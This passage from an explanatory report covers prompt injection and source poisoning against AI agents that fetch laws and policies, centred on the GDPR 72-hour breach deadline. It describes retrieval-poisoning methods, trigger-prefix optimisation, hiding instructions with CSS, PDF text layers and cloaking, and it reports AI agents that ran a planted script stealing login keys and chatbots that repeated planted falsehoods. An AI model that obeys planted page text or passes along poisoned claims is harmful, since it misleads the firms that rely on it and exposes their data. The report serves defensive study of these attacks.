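# Prompt injection and source poisoning in AI agents that read laws and policies on the web

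## How an agent answers a compliance question from the web

A retrieval agent is an AI model that fetches outside documents during a task and answers from them or acts on them. One use is looking up policy content, meaning text that sets rules: laws, regulations, official guidance, standards, terms of service, privacy policies and the files in which websites set rules for machines. The agent often has little evidence of who wrote the text it fetches, and two kinds of attack exploit this. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an AI will read, so that the AI follows them instead of doing its user's task. In source poisoning, an attacker plants or alters documents so that an AI retrieves false content and treats it as fact. Researchers measure both by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system does or says what the attacker wanted.

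A compliance check usually involves two bodies of text. The rule text is the policy content the agent applies, and the document under review is the contract, filing, application or web page the agent checks against it. An attacker may tamper with either. A plain question about the law needs only the rule text.

### Two compliance checkers from 2026

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype for Austria's Erste Bank that checks corporate loan applications against the bank's lending policy. A model reads the policy's 90 numbered paragraphs one at a time and writes out those that place a concrete requirement on the content of an application. Experts can read and correct these rules before the system uses them. For each rule, the model then checks the application and returns one of five verdicts: compliant, non-compliant, policy exception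 (a permitted deviation that staff must document), missing information, or manual review required.

Voboril ran 36 rules on 11 real applications, for a total of 396 checks. The bank already knew of 13 policy exceptions in those applications, and the system flagged 11. It also found some that human reviewers had overlooked, such as missing collateral, but it raised false alarms too, so Voboril treats it as support for reviewers rather than a replacement. Both misses came from wording in the application. In one case, the model identified the exception but marked the rule as compliant because the application already mentioned the exception. In the other, the application ended with a list of covenants (promises a lender requires of a borrower) from an earlier loan, and the model could not determine which loan they belonged to.

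*CTRAG* (Roman, Rafferty and Devereux, 2026) describes a system that takes a control question, such as whether a company's procedures assign staff to roles in a security incident, searches the company's own documents for evidence, and returns pass or fail. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from passages fetched from a search engine or a document index (a stored collection of passages). The team tested it on 240 control questions and 45 PDF documents and compared its verdicts with those of human analysts. The final version had a recall of 85%, meaning it missed roughly one in seven of the cases it should have caught, and an F1-score, which combines recall with precision, of 78%. The team also deployed it as a proof of concept inside one of the Big Four professional services firms.

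Erste Bank's system uses a policy the bank wrote itself, and CTRAG works from a fixed list of questions, so neither takes its rules from the open web. A small firm without a compliance department has no such material, so its agent has to search the web.

### The breach deadline

Suppose a small firm in the EU discovers that someone has copied its customer list, and asks its agent how soon it must report the breach. The answer is in Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The firm must notify its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms. If it reports after 72 hours, it must give reasons for the delay.

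The 72-hour limit still applies as of December 5, 2026, but the EU is considering a change. The European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its own position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position would raise the limit to 96 hours, and firms would have to tell the authority only about breaches likely to cause a high risk (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

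None of this is law. The Council has agreed a mandate for negotiations, but they can't begin until the European Parliament settles its own position, which should happen in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). *Ranking* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments from members of Parliament to the data protection and online privacy rules, so the text could still change considerably. After a deal, the EU would still have to adopt the final text and set the date from which it applies (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026).

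An agent that mistakes the Council's mandate for current law can do more damage than getting the reporting deadline wrong by 24 hours. It could tell a firm not to report a breach that carries some risk but not a high one. Current law requires the firm to report such a breach to the authority, although the Council's text would not.

### From question to action

The lookup begins with text that the firm controls. An employee types a question, and the software adds the agent developer's standing instructions, such as to prefer official sources. The question may not mention a country, which can matter because the GDPR has EU and UK versions.

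The agent then searches. The model writes the query, the search company ranks the results, and site owners write the pages, including any hostile ones. Even when the results are honest, the query affects the answer. White's report and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), both in English, cover the Council's plans for incident reporting but don't give the 96-hour figure. Cornelißen gives it in German and Diario Sabemos in Spanish. Two agents with the same question could therefore get different pictures of the reform if they searched in different languages.

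When the agent fetches a page, the site's owner controls what it receives. For Article 33, that owner might be the EU, through its law database EUR-Lex, the UK government, or a software vendor that has pasted the article into its blog. The agent therefore needs provenance, a record of who issued the document, when, and whether it has changed since. A stronger safeguard is an attestation, a signed statement that ties a document's exact content to its issuer and date. An ordinary copy of a law on a vendor's site comes with neither, even if it is accurate.

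Next, software turns the page or PDF into plain text. The agent's developer chooses the software, while the page's author controls the content, including any text hidden from human visitors. This step can change a rule. In a May 2026 draft of the Digital Omnibus, the Council of the EU (2026) set out a new version of Article 33. The text extracted from that PDF gives the deadline as "9672 hours", or 403 days. Apparently the drafters had struck out 96 and put 72 beside it, and the extraction lost the strike-through. The same text also gives a period as "1830 months", apparently because 18 had been changed to 30. A capable model would probably detect that 403 days cannot be right, but it would then have to choose between 96 and 72 without knowing which was struck out, and both figures come from a draft.

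Systems rarely give the model a whole long document. They cut it into passages and pick the few that best match the question. The developer sets the length and number of passages the model gets, and whoever writes the page controls the wording that the matching depends on. Roman and colleagues tried cutting by sentence, by paragraph and by logical connection, because short passages are good for finding a specific clause and longer ones keep its context. Without that context, a short passage can mislead. Cornelißen's article makes clear near the top that the mandate is not yet law, but several sections later it includes a sentence that translates as "The deadline rises from 72 to 96 hours." If the system selected only that sentence, the model would get what reads like a rule in force, even though the article describes the mandate's status correctly.

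The software then joins the developer's instructions, the employee's question and the selected passages into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This sequence is the model's context, the text from which it generates its answer. Special markers can show where the question ends and a web page begins, but the markers are tokens too, and any effect they have comes from the model's training. No barrier inside the model prevents it from treating text on the page, which a stranger may have written, as an instruction.

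Riley Goodside showed that a text submitted for translation could override the instruction to translate it. The next day, Willison (2022) coined the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Greshake and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*, where the attacker places the instruction in material that an application will retrieve. They demonstrated it on real systems such as Bing Chat.

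Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for, say, a username. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Willison wanted the same separation for language models, but in an April 2023 update he wrote that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their architecture at the time.

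The model produces its verdict from the context, so anyone whose text reached the context may have influenced it. A good answer to the breach question gives the 72-hour limit, when that period starts, the exemption for breaches unlikely to pose a risk, and perhaps a note on the pending reform. A system that can return only pass or fail cannot express doubt, whereas the Erste Bank prototype can return "missing information". It did so in 25 of its 396 checks, mainly because a rule referred to a document that the system could not open.

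The agent may only answer the question, or it may also act on the answer by setting a calendar reminder, drafting the notification or submitting it to the authority. The firm controls this step through the permissions it grants. If the agent uses a 96-hour limit when the law sets 72, it might set a reminder for 90 hours after discovery. A firm that relied on that reminder without rechecking the law would already be 18 hours late when it appeared.

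### Three ways to corrupt the answer

An attacker can put instructions to AI systems on a web page. For example, an agent's search may return an ordinary-looking guide to data breaches that contains an instruction to recommend a certain consultancy or to leave official sources out of the answer. Every statement about the law on the page may be true. The attack works by replacing the task that the firm gave its agent, and it succeeds only if the model follows the instruction rather than treating it as part of the page's content.

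A web page can mislead an agent about a deadline without containing any instructions to it. For example, a tidy guide might say that firms have 96 hours to report "since the reform" and link to the Council's real press release, even though the reform is still pending. The agent would look up the rule as the firm asked, find this deadline and pass it on. A filter that scans pages for instructions to AI systems would not flag the guide, because it contains only a false claim. The pending reform makes this attack easier, since careful readers will have seen the 96-hour figure in genuine official documents. Altering a copy of the rule text has the same effect.

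An attacker can also influence the agent through the document under review. Suppose the firm asks its agent to check a supplier's breach-response plan against Article 33. The plan gives the supplier's staff 96 hours to notify the authority, which makes it non-compliant. To win the contract, the supplier adds an instruction addressed to the agent, or just a sentence saying that lawyers have already approved the deadline. The verdict may then be wrong even if the agent fetched the genuine rule text from EUR-Lex. The document doesn't have to appear in search results, because the firm itself gives it to the agent.

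The three can overlap. A single page may carry both a false deadline and a command to ignore other sources, and an instruction inside a supplier's plan is indirect prompt injection just as it would be on a web page. They are still worth distinguishing because they need different defences. Checking a deadline against EUR-Lex, for example, would expose the false guide, but it would not stop a sentence in the supplier's plan from influencing how the model applies the correct deadline.

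### Errors without an attacker

Many wrong answers don't involve an attacker. The garbled "9672 hours" came from an official PDF. A model may also give a deadline that doesn't exist, or attach a real one to the wrong article, when the passages in its context don't settle the question.

Outdated pages are the most ordinary case. Clarip's *GDPR Article 33 (Full Text)*, a page on a software vendor's site, reproduces an English version printed on April 6, 2016, before the EU finally adopted the law. That version already had the 72-hour deadline, so its age makes no difference on this point. If the EU does extend the deadline to 96 hours, every old copy will give the wrong number until someone updates it. The UK government's page for Article 33 has a warning that it shows the law as originally adopted and that later changes may be missing. An agent can use that warning only if text extraction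 keeps it and passage selection includes it.

An outdated page and a poisoned one can be identical word for word, and either can cause a firm to miss a deadline. Nobody adjusts an honest mistake to fool the agent, however, and other sources will often contradict it. An attacker can try several wordings to see which one the agent repeats, target a particular question, and publish the same false figure on several sites so that they appear to confirm one another. Accuracy on ordinary documents is therefore weak evidence of resistance to attack. Voboril used applications that the bank's own account managers had prepared, and Roman and colleagues used a company's existing files, so both systems' scores measure only honest error.

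## How a hostile page gets retrieved

A false guide that gives firms 96 hours to report a breach can't mislead an agent until a search returns it and the software selects a passage from it. Many early experiments on indirect prompt injection skipped this step by putting the hostile text straight into the context, or by having the user ask about the latest email when that email was the hostile one. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in 11 standard document collections and asked ordinary questions, and the search never returned the planted text. An attacker therefore has to write text that the search will return and that will also influence the model.

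### How a system picks passages

A RAG system usually compares texts by their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred to a few thousand of them, that a model computes from a piece of text. Texts with related meanings get similar lists, so a question about "reporting a hack" can match a passage on "breach notification" even though the two share no words. The usual measure of the match is cosine similarity:

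$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(d)\rVert}$$

$q$ is the question, $d$ is a passage, and $E$ turns each into its embedding. The top of the fraction multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds the products. The bottom divides by their lengths as vectors, so that only their directions count. The result is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If embeddings had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96.

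The system scores the passages in its index against the question and gives the model the $k$ highest-scoring ones, a step engineers call top-$k$ selection. Suppose a firm's index holds four legitimate passages about breaches, $k$ is 3, and an employee asks, "How soon do we have to report a data breach?" An attacker then adds a fifth passage. The scores below are invented.

| Passage | Similarity | Rank before | Rank after |
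|---|---|---|---|
| Planted guide: 96 hours | 0.88 | – | 1 |
| Software vendor's guide: 72 hours | 0.84 | 1 | 2 |
| Law firm's FAQ: 72 hours | 0.81 | 2 | 3 |
| Official text of Article 33: 72 hours | 0.79 | 3 | 4 |
| News report on the Digital Omnibus | 0.74 | 4 | 5 |

The model receives the official text of Article 33 before the attack but not afterwards, when the article ranks fourth. The planted guide scored 0.88, but any score above 0.79 would have pushed Article 33 out. The formula doesn't measure who wrote a passage or whether it is true. Official text can score low because of its legal wording. Article 33 has a "controller" notifying a "supervisory authority", while an attacker can use the employee's own words.

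### Two conditions for a successful attack

In the example, the model still has two genuine passages that give 72 hours, so it may well answer correctly. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) therefore sets two conditions for a successful attack. The retrieval condition is that the planted text must be among the top $k$ passages for the target question. The generation condition is that the text must lead the model to give the attacker's answer, at least when the model reads nothing else.

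A hostile text must be similar enough to the question to be retrieved and must also support the false answer, and these requirements can conflict. A copy of the question would match it perfectly but would contain no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two pieces, one that supports the false answer and one that raises the similarity to the question. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever, the component that does the matching, can use the question itself as the second piece.

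With five planted texts per question, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time. The rate reached 97% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with an index of about 2.7 million clean passages. The attacker in this test could not read the index or query the model or the retriever. But the system typically passed five passages to the model, so the five planted texts could displace every clean one. The attack is harder with only one planted text.

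### A prefix that secures retrieval

Chang and colleagues planted one text per question, with separate parts for retrieval and for the attack. The text opens with a "trigger fragment", a string of about ten tokens that serves only to get the text into the top five retrieved results. The "attack fragment" after it can contain whatever the attacker wants, such as a false answer or a command.

A program finds the trigger by trial and error. It generates thousands of random strings, places each in front of the attack fragment and measures how similar the combined text is to the target question. It keeps the most similar fifth, generates new strings that resemble them, and repeats this for 30 rounds. The attacker needs access to the embedding model, which companies such as OpenAI sell as an online service, but not to the index or to the model that writes the answer. The search takes up to 150,000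 calls to the embedding model, which cost $0.21 per target question with OpenAI's or Voyage AI's model and at most $0.76 with one from Alibaba.

The team tested 100 questions in each of the 11 collections. In seven of them, a trigger of five to ten tokens put the planted text in the top five results for nearly every question. MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages, and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, were harder. In those two, it typically took a trigger of about 15 tokens to put the planted text in the top five for more than 80% of questions.

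The size of the collection made no visible difference. The attack's success depended on how well the honest passages matched the question, which the team measured by the score of the fifth-ranked honest passage. In MS MARCO this score was about 0.82 where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. (In the breach example, where $k$ is 3, the corresponding score is 0.79, for Article 33.) So a question that many pages answer directly and in plain words is harder to attack than one that little has been written about.

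Stronger embedding models did not protect against the attack. On a collection of financial questions, it succeeded for 90% of questions with OpenAI's model and for all of them with the seven others. Rewording the user's question lowered the success rate by less than 10 percentage points in most collections, and the drop disappeared once the attacker prepared for several wordings. However, the attacker has to know or guess which embedding model the target uses. Triggers tuned on the other seven models reached the top five results with OpenAI's model for at most 30% of questions.

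Retrieval did not guarantee a successful attack either. In a test on emails from Enron, an agent running on GPT-4o retrieved the hostile email for all ten questions but gave the attacker's chosen answer in at most 16% of trials. When several GPT-4o agents divided up the work, they ran a planted script that stole the user's login keys in 80% of trials. Chang and colleagues suspect that the agent running the code accepted another agent's request without seeing the email that prompted it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The retrieval results depend on the embedding model, so GPT-4o's age doesn't affect them.

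### One document per question

In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested *PoisonedRAG*'s method with only one planted text per question. It succeeded 25% to 69% of the time, depending on the model and the question set. Their own method, AuthChain, was also limited to one text. Across six models, it averaged 77.8% on Natural Questions, 81.5% on MS MARCO and 87.0% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several documents. The planted text had to compete with the documents in each question set's original collection.

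An AuthChain document directly addresses the question's purpose and connects everything mentioned in the question in one self-contained chain of evidence. It also includes an endorsement from a suitable institution and a recent date. A separate experiment tested the effect of such endorsements and dates on questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory. When a quarter of the documents were false and the rest correct, GPT-4o gave the false answer 2.5% of the time. Adding endorsements and recent dates to the false documents raised this to 46.1%. This matters for policy content because readers expect to see an authority's name and a date, and both are easy to invent.

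The main attack success rates in *One Shot Dominance* are probably somewhat overstated, because the scoring counts any output that contains the attacker's answer. A reply that mentioned 96 hours only to reject it would count as a success. Two defences that make a model weigh the retrieved evidence more carefully lowered the rates, one to 25–60% and the other to 11–52%. With GPT-3.5, three rounds of related conversation before the question lowered them to 54–61%, perhaps because the earlier turns contained support for the right answer.

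Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, presented the false answer as news. Their document first gives the correct answer as what people used to accept. It then describes invented events that overturned that answer and names a series of authorities that supposedly agree on the new one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) had already used a simpler version, with one text per question, that labels the correct answer as outdated. This approach suits law particularly well because laws change. A model trained on text that gives the 72-hour limit can't determine from that training alone whether the EU has since amended it.

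ToxicRAG succeeded in 61% to 91% of cases, but the test conditions favoured the attacker. Lu and colleagues indexed only the honest passages linked to their 100 target questions, then added 100 planted documents. For Natural Questions, the index held 115 to 127 honest passages, so nearly half of its contents were planted. The four models were small, each figure comes from a single run, and the team tested no defences.

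Once a planted document is in the top five results, its content seems to matter more than its exact rank. On Natural Questions, *PoisonedRAG*'s method put a planted document first for 90% of questions but produced the attacker's answer for only 30–46%. ToxicRAG put one first for 47% of questions, yet its success rate was 86–91%.

### Medical and legal collections

Specialist collections are also vulnerable to planted documents. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, tested 225 combinations of three medical collections, three retrievers, five sets of questions and five kinds of planted content. Each planted document was a question followed by the attacker's content. It appeared in the top two results for between 58% and 100% of questions. On a set of Australian legal questions, tested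 with two of the retrievers, the range was 78% to 92%. Rewording the medical questions still left the rate at about 80% in most cases, so an attacker needs only a rough idea of what people will ask. These rates measure retrieval, not how often a model would go on to repeat the planted content.

One might expect a page of unrelated text to drag the embedding far away from the question. Xian and colleagues found that it mostly moves the embedding sideways. If $p$ is the added text and $q \oplus p$ is the question followed by it, then

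$$E(q \oplus p) \approx E(q) + v, \quad \text{where } E(q)\cdot v \approx 0.$$

The shift $v$ is nearly at right angles to the question. The retrievers in this study ranked documents by the inner product, the numerator of the cosine formula, and $v$ barely changes that product. Under cosine similarity, the planted document would score somewhat lower because $v$ makes its vector longer. If $v$ were as long as $E(q)$, the planted document would be 45 degrees from the question and score about 0.71. That could still be enough for it to be retrieved, since with one widely used retriever the honest documents were about 70 degrees from the question, a score of roughly 0.34.

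The team's defence uses the same geometry. The operator of the index collects documents known to be clean for each question it wants to protect, and works out their average embedding $\mu$ and a matrix $\Sigma$ that records how they vary. It then computes for each new document

$$s(d) = (E(d)-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(E(d)-\mu).$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences from the average in directions where clean documents vary little. The operator rejects any document that scores higher than 95% of the clean set. Detection was nearly perfect in almost all of the team's tests, and the filter also caught more than 95% of *PoisonedRAG*'s texts.

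To use this filter, a firm would need a trusted set of documents, and at that threshold it should expect to reject about one clean document in 20. It is also unclear how well the filter would detect a false guide that reads just like the honest ones. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, see this as a general weakness, since many defences look for anomalies and the newer attacks produce fluent text that fits its surroundings. Of the 64 attack papers they reviewed, 42 describe attacks that poison the documents before retrieval. Only four of the 56 defence papers focus mainly on protecting that stage.

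### From a private index to the open web

In all of these experiments, the researchers put the hostile text into the index themselves. This step may be the hardest for an outsider attacking a private index, who needs an accomplice inside the firm, a document that the firm will choose to upload, or a public source that the firm copies automatically. An outsider has almost no way into an index that holds only texts staff have downloaded from EUR-Lex.

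Anyone can publish on the open web, but a search engine determines which pages reach the agent. It ranks pages by how well they match the query and by signals that cosine similarity doesn't measure, such as links from other sites, the reputation of the domain and the age of the page. A week-old site with one article on breach deadlines therefore starts at a large disadvantage to a government domain. An agent's developer can also explicitly favour official issuers.

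Attackers can also exploit these signals. A preference for fresh pages can favour an article about a "new" deadline over a legal provision dating from 2016. Reputation usually applies to a whole site, so an attacker can benefit from it by posting on a well-known forum. After the search, the agent may also select passages from the pages it has fetched, in which case a hostile page has to pass both stages.

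### Steering live AI search

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, the AI Overviews in Google's search results and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, according to his article as reprinted by the Namibian Sun. Anthropic's Claude did not present the ranking as true, and the other chatbots sometimes noted that the page might be a joke. Germain used no trigger string and didn't need access to any system's index.

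He had also picked a question that no other page answered, which is the easiest case by Chang and colleagues' measure. The trick stopped working on at least one chatbot once his page had competition from other sites' coverage of the experiment. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quotes a February 25 answer from Grok that calls the article deliberately fake and recounts the experiment. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says companies are using the same kind of manipulation on questions about health and personal finance.

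*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a more systematic test with similar results. Researchers wrote about several topics on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited a concept the researchers had made up within a week, but most of the other topics were not picked up. The made-up concept may have done best because there were no genuine pages about it to compete with.

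Attackers can also fabricate corroboration for a false claim. In June 2026, Reddit users spread an absurd invented story about the US president and vice president, and backed it with fake posts, screenshots and a fake website. AI search tools treated the story as true, according to Antipov (2026), *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством*. Taking a vote across passages gives a system little protection if one group wrote most of them.

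Fraudsters have a commercial reason to get their pages retrieved. The company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands and checked 6,795 answers (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*). Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that risky shops, such as sites that impersonate a real retailer, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a shop, 57% recommended it and 9% warned the user away. Smaller brands fared worst, and questions about a brand's regional website were especially likely to bring up a risky shop.

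Podqi's figures aren't attack success rates, because nobody knows how many fraudulent shops tried and failed to get into the answers. Deliberate effort does seem to help, however. *Хакеры взломали ИИ-поиск* (Antipov, 2026) reports that, according to the security company Netcraft, tailoring a phishing page to AI search doubles its chances of appearing in ChatGPT's answers. Google and other AI companies are working on the problem, according to Feedbagel's *BBC investigation reveals how AI chatbots are being manipulated to spread misinformation*.

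### Which laboratory results carry over

The laboratory percentages don't carry over to the live web. The 97% success rate applies only when the text is already in the index. Whether a web page gets indexed depends on the search engine, and none of these experiments included one. Trigger strings are the part least likely to work. An outsider usually doesn't know which embedding model a search company uses, and Chang and colleagues did not test their attack against hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keyword matching, or against reranking, in which a second model re-sorts the results. A search engine's spam checks could also penalize a page for a prefix of odd words.

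Agents rewrite the user's question before they search. In one of the email tests, this cut retrieval to 56% for a text that opened with a copy of the user's question, but a text with Chang and colleagues' optimised prefix was still retrieved every time. On the web, an attacker would probably do better with a guide that covers a topic in several natural phrasings than with either of these openings.

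Two findings seem to hold outside the laboratory. A single page can be enough, as Germain showed, and the attacker's chances depend heavily on what else exists on the subject. If the question is how soon a firm must report a breach, an attacker has to outrank years of pages from regulators, law firms and software vendors, nearly all of which give 72 hours. Narrower questions are easier to attack. If the employee asks when the 96-hour limit starts to apply, no accurate page can give a date, because the EU hasn't adopted the change. A planted page that names one would be the only page to answer the question as asked.

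## How hidden instructions reach the model, and how often models obey

A hostile guide to breach reporting can contain an instruction to AI systems in a part of the page that browsers don't display. If a search returns the guide, an employee who opens it in a browser may see nothing wrong, but the agent's software may still pass the instruction to the model. Measured success rates for such attacks range from zero to 92%, and much of that spread comes from differences between the tests.

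### What a browser shows and what an extractor keeps

A web page arrives as HTML, a text file in which tags mark the headings, paragraphs, links and images. Separate styling rules, known as CSS, set the colour, size and position of each element. A browser applies these rules and draws the page. A simple text extractor removes the tags and keeps the words between them, without drawing the page.

CSS can hide text from people without hiding it from the extractor. An author can set a block not to display, shrink it to a single pixel, move it far off the screen, colour it white on a white background or cover it with another element. The words are still in the HTML, and after extraction they look like any other sentence on the page.

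The extractor determines whether text hidden in other places reaches the model. HTML comments are notes developers leave in the code that browsers don't show. Alt text describes an image for people who can't see it. Metadata includes the summaries that search engines and link previews use. A simple extractor drops all three, but an agent that reads the full HTML receives them. Some Unicode characters have no visible shape, so an author can also hide a message inside an ordinary-looking sentence.

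PDFs, the usual format for official documents, have the same gap. A PDF file records which characters to draw, where and in what colour, so white or tiny text works as it does on a web page. A PDF can also contain text that the viewing software never draws. Scanning software uses this feature to add an invisible layer of recognised text to the picture of a page, so that people can search and copy it. But the layer doesn't have to match the picture. A scan could show a 72-hour deadline while its text layer gives 96 hours, and an extractor that reads only the layer would pass on 96. The same trick works in any PDF that someone submits, including contracts and court filings.

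### A fake page about bins

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test of this gap. In September 2026 Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections, which gave the price as £52 a year and £40 for a second bin. The page also contained six instructions for AI systems, each in a different place. He then asked his home system of AI agents about the bins.

| Where Saxton put the instruction | Visible in a browser? | Reached the model? |
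|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | No | No |
| Alt text of an image | No | No |
| Block styled not to display | No | Yes |
| White text on white | No | Yes |
| One-pixel element | No | Yes |
| Note to AI assistants in the page text | Yes | Yes |

Together, the instructions asked the agent to write a file, run a command, create a task, email Saxton's configuration files to an outside address, start another agent, and tell him that the subscription was free. Saxton asked his question in three ways: from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. Each time, the agent gave the correct prices and collection days, listed the four instructions it had received as untrusted text, and obeyed none of them. Saxton then checked for new files, tasks, emails and agents and found none.

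This one-person demonstration used one page and three runs, so it gives no useful estimate of how often models obey. It is better evidence about extraction, since Saxton had earlier found that hidden text got through every extractor he tried. He describes a refusal the model chooses as "a behaviour, not a control", so he doesn't rely on the refusals either.

Of the six instructions, the one to call the subscription free is the closest to an attack on a compliance check. Unlike an unexpected email, which leaves a trace that someone can look for afterwards, a false price or deadline can be found only by comparing the agent's answer with the source.

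### When the agent gets a different page

Anyone who opened the source code of Saxton's page could have found all six instructions. Even that check fails when a site uses cloaking, which means serving different content to different visitors.

A browser or agent that requests a page sends a User-Agent, a short piece of text that names the software, such as ChatGPT-User for OpenAI's fetcher. A site can also check the request's network address, or build a "fingerprint" from details such as installed fonts, screen resolution and language settings. *A Whole New World* (2025) explains how phishing sites have used such fingerprints to show security scanners a harmless page while their human targets got the malicious one. In an attack on an AI agent, the agent gets the malicious page and the person who checks it later gets the harmless one.

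Suppose a site serves agents a different page from the one people see, and an agent reports a 96-hour deadline with a link to the site. A compliance officer follows the link, finds 72 hours and concludes that the model made a mistake. The officer corrects the answer but has no reason to suspect the site, so the agent may use it again. If the hostile version instead contains an instruction to recommend a certain consultancy, the officer finds a page that supports everything the answer says about the law, and approves it. In both cases the evidence was in the server's response to the agent, which is lost unless the agent's software saved a copy.

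*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) measured how often popular sites treat agents differently. In October 2026, the team requested pages from 4,705 sites under 16 identities, including Chrome, the fetchers of several AI companies and an unknown research bot, changing only the declared identity within each comparison. Pages also vary as headlines and advertisements rotate, so the team fetched each one three times as Chrome and counted only differences larger than this normal variation. The method falsely flagged fewer than 1% of sites and caught 97% of the changes the team planted on test pages.

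A visitor that identified itself as ChatGPT-User got the same page as Chrome on 74% of sites, a refusal on 21% and an altered page on 5%. Most of the alterations had little to do with AI. Between 3.2% and 4.6% of sites altered the page for an AI visitor, depending on the name it gave, but 2.9% also did so for an unknown bot, often by sending a shorter or simpler version.

Only four sites served AI systems added text that was missing from their browser version. Three were documentation sites with notes for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, included a bank's sponsored copy in the page it served to every AI visitor, but left it out for people and Google's search crawler.

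The study found only four, but it could not have found the kind of cloaking that matters most for policy content. Chen and colleagues skipped legal pages, so their sample leaves out most terms of service and privacy policies. Their main sample came from the 10,000 most popular domains, which would not include an attacker's new site. They also sent their requests from ordinary network addresses rather than those of the AI companies, so a site that cloaks only for ChatGPT's real addresses would have served their imitation of ChatGPT the same page as any other visitor.

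The refusals may cause more trouble in practice. Government and finance sites tended to refuse every kind of automated visitor. Many of these refusals target impostors. Anthropic's real fetcher, which connects from an address the company has published, received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to Chen and colleagues' imitation of it. A firm that builds its own agent doesn't have such an address. If the regulator's site turns the agent away, the agent may take the rule from a vendor's copy, leaving the firm dependent on whoever maintains that copy. Chen and colleagues also gave six models the refusal page in place of the real one. The share of pages on which the models' answers changed materially was 83 to 100 percentage points higher than it was between two ordinary browser fetches, although the team tested only 38 such pages.

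### Instructions already on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) looked for instructions to AI systems that people had already put on web pages. Its main source was about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts. The researchers searched it for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variations on telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions, and added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet.

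The search produced 31,206 matches, but many came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection. Automatic grouping and manual inspection reduced these to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages. In the Common Crawl part, 9,676 pages contained at least one instance, or about eight in every million. That is a lower bound, because the search would miss instructions in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording, and Common Crawl's crawler would miss any that a site serves only to AI agents.

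Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions, and the most common is a request for random numbers. In Common Crawl, site operators had placed about four in five of the instructions on their own sites. Nearly all the rest were in material that others had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

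The team also sorted the instructions by aim. One instruction can have several aims, so the counts add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent aim | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce junk | 8,894 |
| Keep AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Replace the model's task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 |
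| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets or the developer's instructions | 13 |

Site owners who don't want AI systems to take their content seem to have written a large share of these instructions. Few of the instructions would affect a compliance answer. The closest are on 540 pages of a single host, where the text tells AI systems to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject and to trust no other. If a page with a false deadline carried such an instruction, a system that obeyed it would disregard other sources that might expose the error.

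About 70% of the instances were in places that browsers never display, such as comments, metadata and the HTTP headers that a server sends ahead of the page. The share rises to 87% when text hidden by CSS or page layout is included. The most common way to hide text with CSS or layout was to give it a colour too close to its background. The team could confirm only 236 instances as visible to a person. Another 1,583 had disappeared by the time the team loaded the pages in January 2026.

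### Why page structure lowered obedience

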